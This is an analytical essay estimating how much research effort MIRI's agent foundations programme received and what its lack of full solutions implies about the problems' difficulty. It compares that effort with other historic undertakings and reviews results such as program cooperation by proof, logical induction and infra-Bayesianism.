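Contest scores also predict research ability only loosely. IMO scores alone explained about 8% of the variation in whether people earned mathematics doctorates and how much they published. Agarwal and Gaulé noted that contest problems have known solutions and must be solved in very little time, whereas research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses. That difference is especially large in agent foundations, where researchers often had to work out what the question was.

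MIRI's selection was competitive, but from a small pool. Its 2018 summer programme had more than 170 applications for 30 places, compared with 50 for 20 places the year before. Even with perfect judgement, choosing 30 people from 170 can raise the share of capable people at most 5.7-fold, so any larger effect must come from who applies.

But the applicants may have resembled each other in ways that made success less likely. Fallenstein, Soares, Garrabrant and Herreshoff had all attended MIRI workshops or its summer programme before joining. In 2019 MIRI said it typically found the people it hired or gave job trials through its own workshops. Mathematicians who thought MIRI was asking the wrong questions had little reason to attend. If there is a 50% chance that the shared way of posing the problems prevents anyone who accepts it from succeeding, the 64% in the table falls to 32%, and recruiting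 more people of the same kind could not raise it above 50%.

Some evidence suggests the researchers were not so alike. MIRI said in 2019 that its mathematical researchers each followed their own model and taste, and that it didn't expect them all to see the problem the same way. A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* who was helping the departing theorists organise said they still hadn't settled on a common agenda. People who share a purpose and much of their vocabulary, as these researchers did, can still make different mistakes.

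### Researchers are not equally productive

A count that treats all researcher-years alike ignores very large differences in how much scientists produce. *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2024) describes individual output as following a power law, in which a small minority produce far more than everyone else. *Top performers and top journals* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2026) reports that the top 10% of scientists in Poland produced about half of the country's research over three decades, and the top 1% about a tenth.

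*An investigation on the skewness patterns and fractal nature of research productivity* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Soldatenkova, 2017) found similar inequality among 31,532 Italian professors. Its measure combined the number of papers with the citations each received. In mathematics and computer science, 70% of professors scored below the average.

In the Polish data, scientists in the top tenth produce on average five times as much as the average scientist, and those in the other nine tenths produce about 0.56 times as much. MIRI's 43 researcher-years could therefore be equivalent to 24 average ones if nobody on the team was in the top tenth, 215 if everybody was, and 430 if everybody was in the top 1%. This range is much wider than the range of researcher-years consistent with the staffing records.

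Under the constant-rate model, if a problem takes standard researchers 1,000 researcher-years on average, a standard team fails 96% of the time after 43 researcher-years, and a team ten times as able fails 65% of the time. If the problem takes 100 researcher-years on average, the standard team fails 65% of the time and the more able team about 1%. Someone who thinks MIRI's researchers were among the best in the world should therefore be much more confident that the problems are not of moderate difficulty.

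Unequal output does not necessarily reflect unequal ability, though. Another explanation, which sociologists of science call cumulative advantage, is that early success brings money, jobs and attention, which make later success more likely. If so, the gap in output should widen as scientists age. Cumulative advantage cannot explain differences among the youngest scientists, which some researchers attribute to a "sacred spark" that makes certain people outstanding from the start.

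The two are hard to separate using publication data. Kwiek and Roszka found that between 2010 and 2015 the top tenth of Polish mathematicians placed 17% of their papers in highly ranked journals, compared with 7% for the rest. But they gave extra weight to papers in prestigious journals when they ranked the mathematicians, so part of that gap comes from their method.

In a better test, Agarwal and Gaulé compared IMO contestants who had just reached the score for a medal, or for a higher medal, with those who had just missed it. The medal made no clear difference to later careers, although the estimates were imprecise. That suggests the link between scores and later work comes mostly from skill the contestants already had, which could come from practice as well as natural gifts.

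### Ten people for two years, or two people for ten

Ten people working for two years and two people working for ten years both add up to 20 researcher-years. If a newcomer needs a year to become productive, the group of ten has 10 productive years in total and the pair has 18. If it takes 18 months, the totals are 5 and 17.

Some people learned much faster than that. According to MIRI, Soares worked through much of its course list in time for a workshop in December 2013, and by the time MIRI announced his appointment he was writing several papers with Fallenstein. Garrabrant was producing many technical results before he finished his doctorate. But MIRI hired them partly because they had learned quickly, so they are a poor guide to how long a typical mathematician would take. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 so that skilled people could spend three to six months retraining, after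 which they might move to alignment full time.

Producing results is also easier than finding the right direction. Demski had been at MIRI for up to two years before he turned towards learning-based theories, around December 2018. MIRI wrote in 2019 that years often pass between sizeable results in its kind of research, so a researcher who leaves after two years may well have had no sizeable result yet.

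The larger group has an advantage if the main obstacle is finding the right person. If one mathematician in 30 has the needed ability, a group of ten has a 29% chance of including one, and a group of two has a 7% chance. The narrow count mixes the two arrangements, with a few people who stayed for most of a decade and several who left sooner.

Some work may have to be done in sequence, however many people are available. In Soares's view, certain theoretical advances need one researcher to withdraw and think for years, as with Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. *How to parallelize "inherently" serial theory work*, a discussion on LessWrong, took up this view and asked for ways to divide such work among many people.

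Suppose a solution needs three ideas, each building on the last and each taking five years to develop. It will take 15 years whether two people work on it or 200. In the 11 years from 2013 to the MIRI team's closure, a team of 200 would have put in 2,200 researcher-years and still had no solution. If the problems are like this, the best explanation for the failure is that too little time had passed, rather than a shortage of researchers.

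Extra ability could still help. If more able researchers needed two years for each idea, they would finish in six years. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly argues that even where adding more AI researchers brings little benefit, each one could become more intelligent. This is one way Soares and Yudkowsky could be right to prefer cognitive enhancement to hiring, but it depends on the work being sequential, which nobody has shown.

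In a comment on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), an employee gave the personal opinion that the Agent Foundations team had produced a lot of good research, while an ambitious project with many people in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. The comparison is suggestive, but it cannot show that small teams work better because the projects had different aims.

Long sequences of work also need stable funding, which the theorists have lacked since 2024. A commenter on the June 2024 newsletter reported that a network called AFFINE had applied for money on behalf of several theorists but received relatively little, and that they were still mostly applying separately.

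### The case for taking a small team's failure seriously

Someone can accept that the total effort was small and still think the failure is informative, because in pure theory one exceptional person can matter more than hundreds of others. Grigori Perelman, who had a perfect IMO score in 1982, proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002. Leading mathematicians had failed for about a century to solve this problem about the possible shapes of three-dimensional spaces, and many thought it might take another.

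MIRI looked for exceptional people, paid them to work on the problems, and kept some of them for seven or eight years. Their published theorems show that they could do serious mathematics. They also had a better view than outsiders of how much remained to be done, and MIRI (2024) judged that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress on alignment compared with what was needed. Suppose people like them could solve the problems, and MIRI recruited well enough that each person had a 1 in 20 chance of doing so. A group of 30 would then all fail only 21% of the time, so their failure would favour, by a factor of 4.7, the view that nobody like them can succeed.

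This argument wrongly treats all of the roughly 30 people as if they had persisted as long as the few who stayed longest. Only about six worked on the problems for seven years or more: Yudkowsky, Garrabrant, Demski, probably Eisenstat, and, outside MIRI, Stuart Armstrong and Vanessa Kosoy, neither of whom did so full time throughout. Many of the other two dozen gave a few hours a week or left within two years. With six people and the same generous figure of one in 20, the factor falls from 4.7 to 1.4.

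Perelman is also an example chosen because he succeeded. Only 0.2% of the IMO contestants in Agarwal and Gaulé's data went on to win a Fields Medal, and most people with excellent scores never solve a famous problem. Perelman also had a precise conjecture to prove, which MIRI's researchers often lacked.

The insiders' pessimism deserves some weight, though it partly reflected how soon they expected advanced AI to arrive. In a comment on the June 2024 newsletter, someone at MIRI explained that its leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the commenter personally thought it was good that the work existed.

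### What would show that more ability helps

The most direct evidence would come from comparing people of different measured ability who had worked on the same problems for the same length of time, but there are too few researchers for this. If IMO scores explained 8% of the variation in progress on agent foundations, as they do for mathematical careers, a study would need about 95 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the link at the usual 5% significance threshold. That is two or three times as many people as have worked on the problems.

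Someone could model such a study on MIRI's summer programme. Organisers could test all qualified applicants, admit some of them by lottery, and later ask outside mathematicians to judge their work without seeing the test scores. The lottery matters because ordinary admissions would accept low scorers only if they had other strengths, which could hide the effect of ability.

Another experiment could test Soares and Yudkowsky's narrower claim that people at today's level cannot reliably recognise a false solution. Researchers could collect ideas that looked promising but later proved wrong, then show them to people who had not seen the refutations. One test case could be an informal conjecture about proof length and logical counterfactuals (claims about what would follow if some mathematical fact were different), to which Eisenstat found a counterexample before he joined MIRI. If stronger mathematicians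 found such flaws much more often than weaker ones, that would be good evidence that ability matters for the part of the work that worries Soares and Yudkowsky most.

Even a strong effect would not show that human ability is insufficient. It might mean that funders should look harder for the most able people. Agarwal and Gaulé (2020) found that IMO contestants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than equally talented contestants from rich ones. Many of the people best suited to the problems may therefore never have become mathematicians or heard of MIRI. The case for insufficient ability would be much stronger if several of the world's best mathematicians worked on agent foundations for years and did better than everyone before them, but kept mistaking false solutions for real ones.

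## Comparing the effort with that spent on other problems

Computer scientists have spent perhaps 20 to 40 times as much effort on one question, P versus NP, as theorists have spent on all of agent foundations. P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The ratio uses the middle count of 149 researcher-years for agent foundations by September 2026 and an estimate for P versus NP from Dearnaley's *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026). Dearnaley was trying to put numbers on a scale of difficulty drawn by Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic, which runs from trivial through the steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP to impossible.

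### How Dearnaley made his estimates

He got most of his figures by asking language models for Fermi estimates, rough calculations from guessed quantities. For the steam engine he counted only work on safety, because engines ran well long before they stopped exploding. For Apollo he counted all American rocketry and the foreign work that led to it, because he saw no clean way to separate safety work from the rest.

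| Undertaking | Period | Person-years | Multiple of agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 | 100–200 |
| Rocketry through Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million | 22,000–25,000 |
| P versus NP | 1971–2026 | 3,000–6,000 | 20–40 |
| All AI safety | 2001–2026 | 3,600–27,000 | 24–180 |

These figures are in person-years rather than researcher-years. Boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000 of the steam total, which falls to between 2,600 and 9,500 without them. The P versus NP figure depends mostly on how much of the surrounding theory is included. Dearnaley guessed "very arbitrarily" that a solution would take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in all, a range that overlaps with the one for steam safety and is far below Apollo's total. He places P versus NP beyond Apollo on the scale because few people are able or willing to work on it, so funding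 could not produce a solution the way it produced a Moon landing.

For AI safety, he collected several estimates from versions of ChatGPT and Claude, most of them starting from McAleese's headcounts. One ran from 3,500 to 7,900 and another from 12,000 to 26,000, and he could find no clear reason for the gap. He took the lowest and highest figures, added 100 to 1,200 for relevant work on how language models learn, and used about 10,000 as a midpoint. One estimate, 5,000 to 7,500, started higher than several of the others, even though it used a stricter definition of a safety researcher and should have been lower.

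### Checking three of the figures

The largest entry in the steam estimate contains a slip. Multiplying 500 to 1,500 inspectors by 45 years gives 22,500 to 67,500 person-years, not the printed 10,000 to 20,000. The printed figure makes more sense if 500 to 1,500 was the number of inspectors at the end of the period, because steady growth from zero would halve the product, to between 11,000 and 34,000.

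Dearnaley's estimate for Apollo can be checked against the programme's peak employment and its cost. Apollo employed about 400,000 people at its peak in the mid-1960s, including contractors. His 3.2 to 3.6 million person-years for 1958 to 1972 work out to an average of 213,000 to 240,000 people, a little over half the peak, which is possible. But he also put the cost at roughly $200 billion in today's money. Even if NASA had spent nothing on hardware, that would leave about $60,000 per person-year, too little for American engineers. The true total may be nearer half his figure, but it would still be more than 10,000 times the effort on agent foundations.

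Dearnaley's total of 27,000 researcher-years for AI safety also looks too high. By rough counts, about five people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2012 and 150 in 2022. If the number grew at a steady rate between those years and kept growing at that rate until 2026, the total is about 1,700 researcher-years. Dearnaley also counted part-time and academic work, which could plausibly double this estimate, but 27,000 is about 16 times 1,700.

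### Agent foundations as a share of AI safety

If AI safety has received 10,000 researcher-years in total, which is Dearnaley's midpoint, then about 1.5% of that effort went into agent foundations. Given the ranges for both totals, the share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 8%. With the lower AI safety total of 1,700 researcher-years, it would be about 9%. Agent foundations is a small part of AI safety on any of these figures.

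The middle count is between 2.5% and 5% of the effort spent on P versus NP. That comparison is slightly unfair, because Dearnaley's figure for P versus NP includes some neighbouring theory and the middle count leaves such theory out. The central wide count of 1,300 researcher-years would be 22% to 43% of the effort on P versus NP, but it includes academics who never had MIRI's problems in mind. A fair ratio lies somewhere between these two ranges.

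Thermodynamics may be a better comparison than any of the four undertakings in the table, since it was theoretical groundwork for a practical safety problem. Dearnaley estimates that 500 to 1,200 of the person-years spent on steam safety went into thermodynamics, through the work of Carnot, Joule, Clausius, Kelvin, Rankine and about 50 others. Agent foundations has had between an eighth and a third of that. If agent foundations is to AI what thermodynamics was to steam, the field is still at an early stage. But nobody knows whether it is, and people think of thermodynamics as a comparison because it succeeded.

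Dearnaley doubts that alignment as a whole resembles P versus NP. He argues that anyone who thinks it does must believe that much current safety work will not carry over to superintelligent systems, and that success requires an abstract advance very few people are pursuing. He gives agent foundations as one possible source of such an advance. He expects AI safety to resemble air or nuclear safety, where engineers add one precaution after another, more than it resembles cryptography. He concedes that it might need a new body of knowledge, as air safety needed aerodynamics.

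If both beliefs are right, most of the 3,600 to 27,000 person-years spent on AI safety went to work that doesn't matter for the hardest part of the problem, and the relevant effort is closer to 149 person-years.

### The small-field argument

Some people in AI safety see the low totals as grounds for hope. In 2022, when about 150 people worked full time on technical AI safety, they argued that thousands or tens of thousands of scientists usually work for decades for each one who makes a significant breakthrough, apart from some lucky cases early in the Enlightenment. They therefore expected a field that small, and barely a decade old, to have made little progress. Their remedy was to recruit tens of thousands of researchers and keep them working on the problem for several decades.

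Another part of the argument is about how research feels to the people doing it. Two years before he and his brother achieved powered flight, Wilbur Wright thought it was fifty years away. Researchers who feel lost may be decades from a solution or quite close to one, so their despair is poor evidence of how far away it is.

Taken literally, this implies that the problem is very hard. Twenty thousand people working for thirty years would put in 600,000 researcher-years, about 4,000 times the middle count. Someone who thinks alignment needs that much work disagrees with the pessimists mainly about whether humanity could do it.

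Critics doubt that adding many more researchers would help. They point out that a company with a hard technical problem assigns a few of its best people to it, and would get nowhere by assigning 10,000. When a field has no clear measure of success, newcomers tend to settle on whatever is easy to count, as psychologists did with statistical significance. They also take up the time of experienced researchers who might otherwise make progress. One critic thought promising new research agendas had become rarer over the previous five years, even as the number of people grew. A defender replied that new research groups were appearing everywhere. The critic agreed, but thought nearly all of them were pursuing agendas at least five years old.

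If the critic is right, extra researcher-years add less than a simple total suggests. But the objection is to adding many people quickly, so it does not show that 149 researcher-years were enough.

### Turing, Shannon and Wiles

A stronger reply to the small-field argument is that some of the most important conceptual advances took one person a few years.

In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the decision problem, which asks whether a mechanical procedure can determine if any given logical formula is valid. Alan Turing heard about it in Max Newman's lectures at Cambridge in the spring of 1935. He had to define "mechanical procedure" before he could show that none could solve the problem, and he gave Newman a draft about a year later. At Princeton, Alonzo Church had reached the same answer slightly earlier by another route, after several years' work with his students Stephen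 Kleene and Barkley Rosser. Turing, Church, Kleene and Rosser together probably spent 10 to 15 researcher-years on this work.

Claude Shannon described an early version of his theory of communication in a 1939 letter and published the theory in 1948. In between, he also worked on gun-aiming systems and cryptography for the war effort. If he gave the theory a third of his time over those nine years, it took him 3 researcher-years.

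Andrew Wiles began working on Fermat's Last Theorem in 1986 and gave up nearly all his other research for it. He announced a proof in 1993, a referee's questions exposed a gap, and he repaired it the following year with Richard Taylor. That comes to a little over 8 researcher-years.

On these figures, a shortage of researchers seems a poor explanation for the limited progress in agent foundations. The field has had more than ten times the effort that Wiles and Taylor needed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and Scott Garrabrant alone spent about as long at MIRI as Wiles spent on the theorem.

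All three men, however, built on a great deal of earlier work. Turing relied on the formal logic that Gottlob Frege began in 1879 and on Kurt Gödel's method of turning statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Shannon drew on papers from the 1920s by Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, two engineers in the Bell telephone system. Wiles proved a case of a conjecture about elliptic curves that grew out of questions Yutaka Taniyama raised in 1955. He knew that this case would prove Fermat's Last Theorem only because Ken Ribet had established the connection in 1986.

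Nobody has counted the effort behind these foundations, but simple assumptions suggest its scale.

| Result | Final work, researcher-years | Assumed earlier effort | Earlier researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing on computability | 1 | 10 logicians, 1879–1935 | 560 |
| Shannon on information | 3 | 10 engineers, 1924–1948 | 240 |
| Wiles on Fermat | 8 | 20 number theorists, 1955–1986 | 620 |

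The last step took about 1% of the total or less in each case. Agent foundations also builds on earlier work, including Turing's and Gödel's, so having earlier work to build on doesn't by itself explain why Turing succeeded and MIRI did not. The explanation depends on how much of the necessary groundwork already existed when each of them started. Turing could take up a question that Hilbert's school had spent years making precise. If agent foundations is at the stage logic had reached in 1890, its researchers are doing the equivalent of the earlier work in the table, and their effort should be compared with that work rather than with Turing's one year.

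The comparison with Wiles is also flawed because his 8 researcher-years cover only one successful attempt, while the 149 cover everyone who tried agent foundations. When a German prize for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem opened in 1908, people sent in 621 attempts in the first year. If each took a month, those attempts alone took about 52 researcher-years, and mathematicians had already been trying and failing to prove the theorem for more than two and a half centuries.

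### Why successes are a biased sample

People remember Turing, Shannon and Wiles because they succeeded. Suppose 1,000 small teams each spend 10 researcher-years on a different problem, and each problem takes 1,000 researcher-years on average, with a constant chance of success per researcher-year. About ten teams will succeed. A historian who studies only those ten will find that each needed at most 10 researcher-years, and may conclude that a small team with a few years is enough, even though the other 990 teams had the same resources and produced no famous result.

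The same thing is now happening with AI. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described the models' results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Because nobody announces the failures, the success rate can't be calculated from a list of solved problems.

The small-field argument has the same bias, because it counts only the scientists behind breakthroughs. Its sample also excludes large fields that never produced one. Estimating how often a given amount of effort succeeds requires a list of problems chosen without regard to whether anyone solved them.

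### How long conjectures stay open

The best such list comes from the forecasting project AI Impacts. In 2014 its researchers collected mathematical conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports the results from an updated version of the list.

The analysis accounts for open conjectures with a Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical statisticians use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Suppose mathematicians solved one conjecture after 20 years and another after 100, while a third has been open for 50 years and a fourth for 150. After 20 years, three of the four are still open. The third has only been open for 50 years, so it leaves the count then, and one of the remaining two is solved at 100 years. The estimated share still open after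 100 years is therefore ¾ × ½, or 38%. Using only the two solved conjectures would give an estimate of zero.

On the real list, the share of conjectures still open halves about every 117 years, so an open conjecture has roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year. A typical conjecture would have had a 6% chance of being resolved in the 11 years between MIRI turning to agent foundations and closing its team. Three independent conjectures would all still be open 82% of the time, so by this standard MIRI's record is what one would expect.

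Bergal warned of several biases that skew the list in different ways. People may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make conjectures look easier to solve than they are. They may also be more likely to remember a conjecture because it proved hard, which would have the opposite effect.

A more serious limitation is that the data measure calendar time, not effort. If a conjecture has one full-time mathematician working on it on average, half of all conjectures are resolved within 117 researcher-years, and 149 would be enough for 59% of them. If a typical conjecture attracts as many people as P versus NP, which Dearnaley estimates at 55 to 110 at any time, resolving half would take between 6,400 and 13,000 researcher-years, and 149 would be enough for less than 2%. The failure of agent foundations is therefore mildly surprising under the first assumption and entirely normal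 under the second.

The rate may also be out of date. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten further advances in mathematics by its model Astra, then unreleased, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, said such models were dramatically changing how mathematicians do research. This makes a half-life of 117 years a poor forecast, though it doesn't affect how surprising the record up to 2024 was. Tao thought the models were especially good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, but they can only do that with problems that somebody has already written down.

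Most of agent foundations isn't on such a list. The time a conjecture stays open is measured from when someone states it exactly, and finding the exact statement can take much longer than the proof. Gottfried Leibniz hoped in the late seventeenth century for a method of settling arguments by calculation. Hilbert and Ackermann's precise version of the question was answered 8 years after they posed it, but about 250 years after Leibniz. The conjecture data can help estimate how long a question in agent foundations would stay open once someone states it as a conjecture, but not how long it takes to get to that point.

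### Researcher-years as trials

Davidson faced a similar difficulty with artificial general intelligence, which nobody can specify as exactly as a theorem. He used the conjectures as one of four reference classes (groups of comparable cases), and thought this class had the best data but was the least relevant. He gave more weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His 11 historical examples took a median of 75 years, but all of them had succeeded, so to allow for selection bias he conservatively estimated that such a field had a 25% chance of reaching its goal within a century.

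He also measured effort in researcher-years, with each 1% increase in the running total as one trial. Going from 100 researcher-years to 101 then has the same chance of success as going from 10,000 to 10,100. The choice follows from a standard economic model of research:

d*A*/d*t* = *δLA*^*φ*

Here *A* is the level of progress, *L* is the number of researchers, *δ* is a constant, and *φ* describes how far earlier progress helps or hinders later work. Evidence from twentieth-century research suggests that *φ* is below 1, since the number of researchers grew exponentially while progress grew at a fairly steady rate. Adding up the progress over time then gives

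*A* = *kR*^(1/(1 − *φ*))

where *R* is the total of researcher-years so far and *k* is a constant. A 1% rise in *R* always raises *A* by the same percentage. If *φ* is 0.5, for example, it raises *A* by about 2%. Davidson assumed that each percentage gain in *A* has the same unknown chance of reaching the goal, so each percentage gain in *R* does too.

He rejected the simpler option of treating every researcher-year as a trial. In a field that grows exponentially, that option puts most of the probability of success in a few decades. It also leaves a forecaster as confident of success next year after a thousand years of failure as before them, because the growing number of trials each year makes up for the falling chance that each one succeeds.

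Davidson's preferred method needs a starting total. For agent foundations, the middle count was about 12 researcher-years by the end of 2012, so reaching 149 took 253 increases of 1%, or about three and a half doublings. If the first trial has a 1 in *N* chance of succeeding, his usual settings make the probability that all *n* trials fail (*N* − 1)/(*N* − 1 + *n*).

| Initial chance of success per doubling | Probability of no success by September 2026 | Chance of success in the next doubling |
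|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 1% |
| 6% | 81% | 5% |
| 25% | 45% | 13% |
| 50% | 22% | 18% |

The 6% is Davidson's central value for general AI, used here only as an example. Someone who began at 50% would, even after losing most of their optimism, still give the next doubling a higher chance than the person who began at 6% ever gave any doubling.

The result also depends on the starting total, since counting from 1 researcher-year instead of 12 lowers the 81% to 68%. A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* objected that the "first trial" of an open-ended project is not a clear-cut event, let alone one with a sensible probability. The objection seems stronger for agent foundations than for general AI, because the theorists have kept revising their questions. Someone working on embedded agency in 2018 may have been continuing the programme of 2013 or making one of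 the first attempts at a different problem.

Davidson thought his method applied when forecasters are deeply uncertain about a project's difficulty and have no evidence for a particular duration, which describes agent foundations well. The method requires that people be able to recognise success, but not that they can state the goal exactly. For projects with visible warning signs, he suggested forecasting when the signs will appear rather than when the project will finish. In agent foundations, a natural sign would be most of the field agreeing on the right way to state one of its main problems. Forecasters could ask how many more doublings of effort that will take, and they could tell when it had happened.

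## What the work produced and how it was judged

Agent foundations researchers have proved theorems, built new frameworks and stated their problems more clearly, but have not fully solved any of the main ones. Their partial results are still evidence about how hard the problems are. In the five-step version of the constant-rate model, one finished step was far more informative than the lack of a full solution, so the estimate of difficulty depends heavily on whether any of these results deserves to count as a step.

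### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem makes it hard for an agent to trust its successor, but in 2013 and 2014 six researchers led by Mihály Bárász found a use for it in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. One program, FairBot, looks for a proof that its opponent will stay silent against it. If FairBot finds one, it stays silent too. Otherwise it betrays its opponent.

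Two FairBots both stay silent when they face each other, even though each is waiting for a guarantee from the other. If there were a proof that both stay silent, each would find it and stay silent, so the existence of the proof would make its conclusion true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove this implication can also prove the conclusion, so the proof exists and both programs find it. The two programs don't have to be copies of each other, and a program that betrays FairBot can't take advantage of it, because FairBot will find no proof that such a program stays silent.

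The original argument gave the programs unlimited time to search. In 2016 Andrew Critch, working alone, extended it to programs that can check only proofs up to a certain length. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) belatedly announced the finished paper.

Much remains open. Real parties can rarely read each other's code, and if several bargains are possible, each side may hold out for a different one. FairBot also follows a fixed rule instead of comparing its options, so it doesn't help answer the harder question of what an agent should assume would happen if it chose differently.

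### Probabilities for unproved claims

Logical induction grew out of two simpler methods that didn't fit together, according to Soares (2016) in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. One method respected logical relationships. For example, if two claims could not both be true, it gave them probabilities that added up to at most 1. The other learned from patterns, so after seeing enough digits of pi, it would assign a distant digit the same probability of being a 5 as a 3. Soares did not think either method was very interesting on its own, but MIRI was surprised that the simplest way of getting each ability seemed incompatible with the other.

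Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues combined the two abilities later in 2016 by imagining a market in mathematical claims. A share in a claim pays a dollar if the claim turns out to be true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for that claim. Suppose the price of "this digit is a 7" stayed near 30 cents for one unknown digit of pi after another. A trader who kept selling would collect 30 cents a share and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, so the profit would grow without limit. The group required prices that no efficient trading program could exploit for unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount, and gave an algorithm that finds such prices. Many other good properties follow from this requirement, including a reasonable degree of trust by the reasoner in its own future beliefs.

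The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees concern the long run, so its probabilities on any particular day could be poor. It also leaves the problem of how to make decisions largely unsolved. An agent can assign excellent probabilities to mathematical claims and still not know how to reason about an action that its own program will never take.

### A restatement and a scorecard

*Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, maps the problems without solving them. It divides the field into four areas, which MIRI then used to score its progress. Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations research, had predicted how far the published work of 2018 would advance each area. MIRI reported his later assessment alongside the predictions. A score of 1 means limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest.

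| Area | Main question | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | How should an agent choose when it is part of the world? | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | How can it represent a world larger than itself? | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | How can it trust a successor or helper? | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | How can it stop its own parts from pursuing other goals? | 2 | 2 |
| Other | Work that cuts across the areas | 2 | 2 |

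None of the scores was higher than predicted, and three were lower. Garrabrant had not expected MIRI to keep so much of its research private that year, which explains at least part of the shortfall. MIRI warned that the scores did not measure its overall progress and called the published work "interesting (though not groundbreaking)".

Sam Eisenstat produced two of the results. One solved a version of the successor problem for agents that are uncertain about mathematics. The other, produced in 2017, gave an ordinary Bayesian solution to a basic problem that had helped push MIRI towards non-Bayesian tools such as logical induction. So at least one obstacle that had shaped the programme was easier to get around than MIRI had thought.

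### Three later frameworks

A standard Bayesian learner starts with hypotheses that each give exact probabilities for everything it might observe. The usual guarantees assume that one of the hypotheses is true, but an agent cannot hold a complete description of a world that contains it. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced in 2020, allows incomplete hypotheses. For example, a hypothesis might specify that every second bit in a sequence is zero and give no probabilities for the others. The agent then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across the possibilities the hypothesis allows.

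MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) lists infra-Bayesianism among the year's most interesting public work, mainly because it seemed to apply to so many problems. But an infra-Bayesian agent still needs at least one of its partial hypotheses to be true, and it is unclear how well an agent with realistic computing power could use the method.

Garrabrant developed finite factored sets on his own and presented them in 2021. They can be used to infer which of two events came first from probabilities alone. Suppose someone sends a stream of bits, 90% of them ones, and noise flips 10% of the bits at random. Whether a bit flips is independent of the bit sent but strongly related to the bit received. Half of the received zeros are errors, compared with about 1% of the received ones. Given two unlabelled columns of bits, an observer could therefore work out which column was sent. Standard methods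 would find only that the columns are correlated, because they use just the variables they are given. Garrabrant's method also uses variables built from them, such as whether the two bits match. The original theory covers only finite sets of possibilities, and he left applying it to embedded agents for later work.

Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025), also the work of one person, concerns how different minds could come to share concepts. It can be pictured as a filing system in which each note carries the names of the questions it helps to answer, and anyone with a question reads all the notes that carry its name. A good system keeps the reading short for every combination of questions. Eisenstat showed that any two nearly perfect systems for the same facts must keep nearly the same information in corresponding places. If minds organise their knowledge this well, they should have similar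 concepts. But some sets of facts have no nearly perfect system, and the theorem does not provide a way to find the notes inside a trained AI.

### Results per researcher-year

MIRI seems to have produced major results more slowly after 2016. The table divides the narrow count by the number of results that MIRI's own staff produced, including Cartesian frames (2020) and reflective oracles (2015). Reflective oracles are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can also consult the device, and they let equally powerful agents reason about one another.

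| Period | Researcher-years | Major results | Researcher-years per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 12.2 | Cooperation between programs, reflective oracles, logical induction | 4.1 |
| 2017–2020 | 16.5 | *Embedded Agency*, Cartesian frames | 8.3 |
| 2021 to mid-2024 | 10.0 | Finite factored sets | 10.0 |

The decline could easily be chance. If MIRI had produced results at the same rate throughout, there would still be a 28% chance of at least three of the six falling in the first period. MIRI also kept much of its research private from 2018, and someone else might choose a different list of results. Outside MIRI, Kosoy's group had put in about 4.5 researcher-years by the end of 2020, the year it produced infra-Bayesianism, which is close to MIRI's early rate.

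It is harder to say how much closer these results brought researchers to solving the original problems. They made the most progress on assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. On decisions involving copies of an agent, they solved a special case but left open the general question about imagined choices. Eisenstat's result covered one version of the problem of trusting a successor, but Demski was working on that subject again in 2025.

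In 2015, Nate Soares set a benchmark of having a fully naturalised AIXI by 2020, which MIRI called "very ambitious" in a 2016 fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which stands outside the world it reasons about. A naturalised version would be part of that world. Soares thought logical induction was a promising step towards it. MIRI's review of its work in 2020 described new frameworks that might help, but no naturalised AIXI.

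Logical induction is the best candidate for a finished step. If it is one, and the steps are about equally hard, it is strong evidence that the problems are not extremely hard. That evidence would matter more than any plausible correction to the staffing figures. Insiders disagree about how to count it. One member of MIRI's Agent Foundations team regarded logical induction as an insight of genius but did not think it was especially valuable for alignment.

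### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give MIRI and found the institute's research especially difficult to evaluate, so it reviewed five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Four concerned probabilities for mathematical claims: the two precursors of logical induction, logical induction itself, and a draft by Kosoy on what it means to approximate an answer that would take too much computation to find. The fifth was Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper on proof systems.

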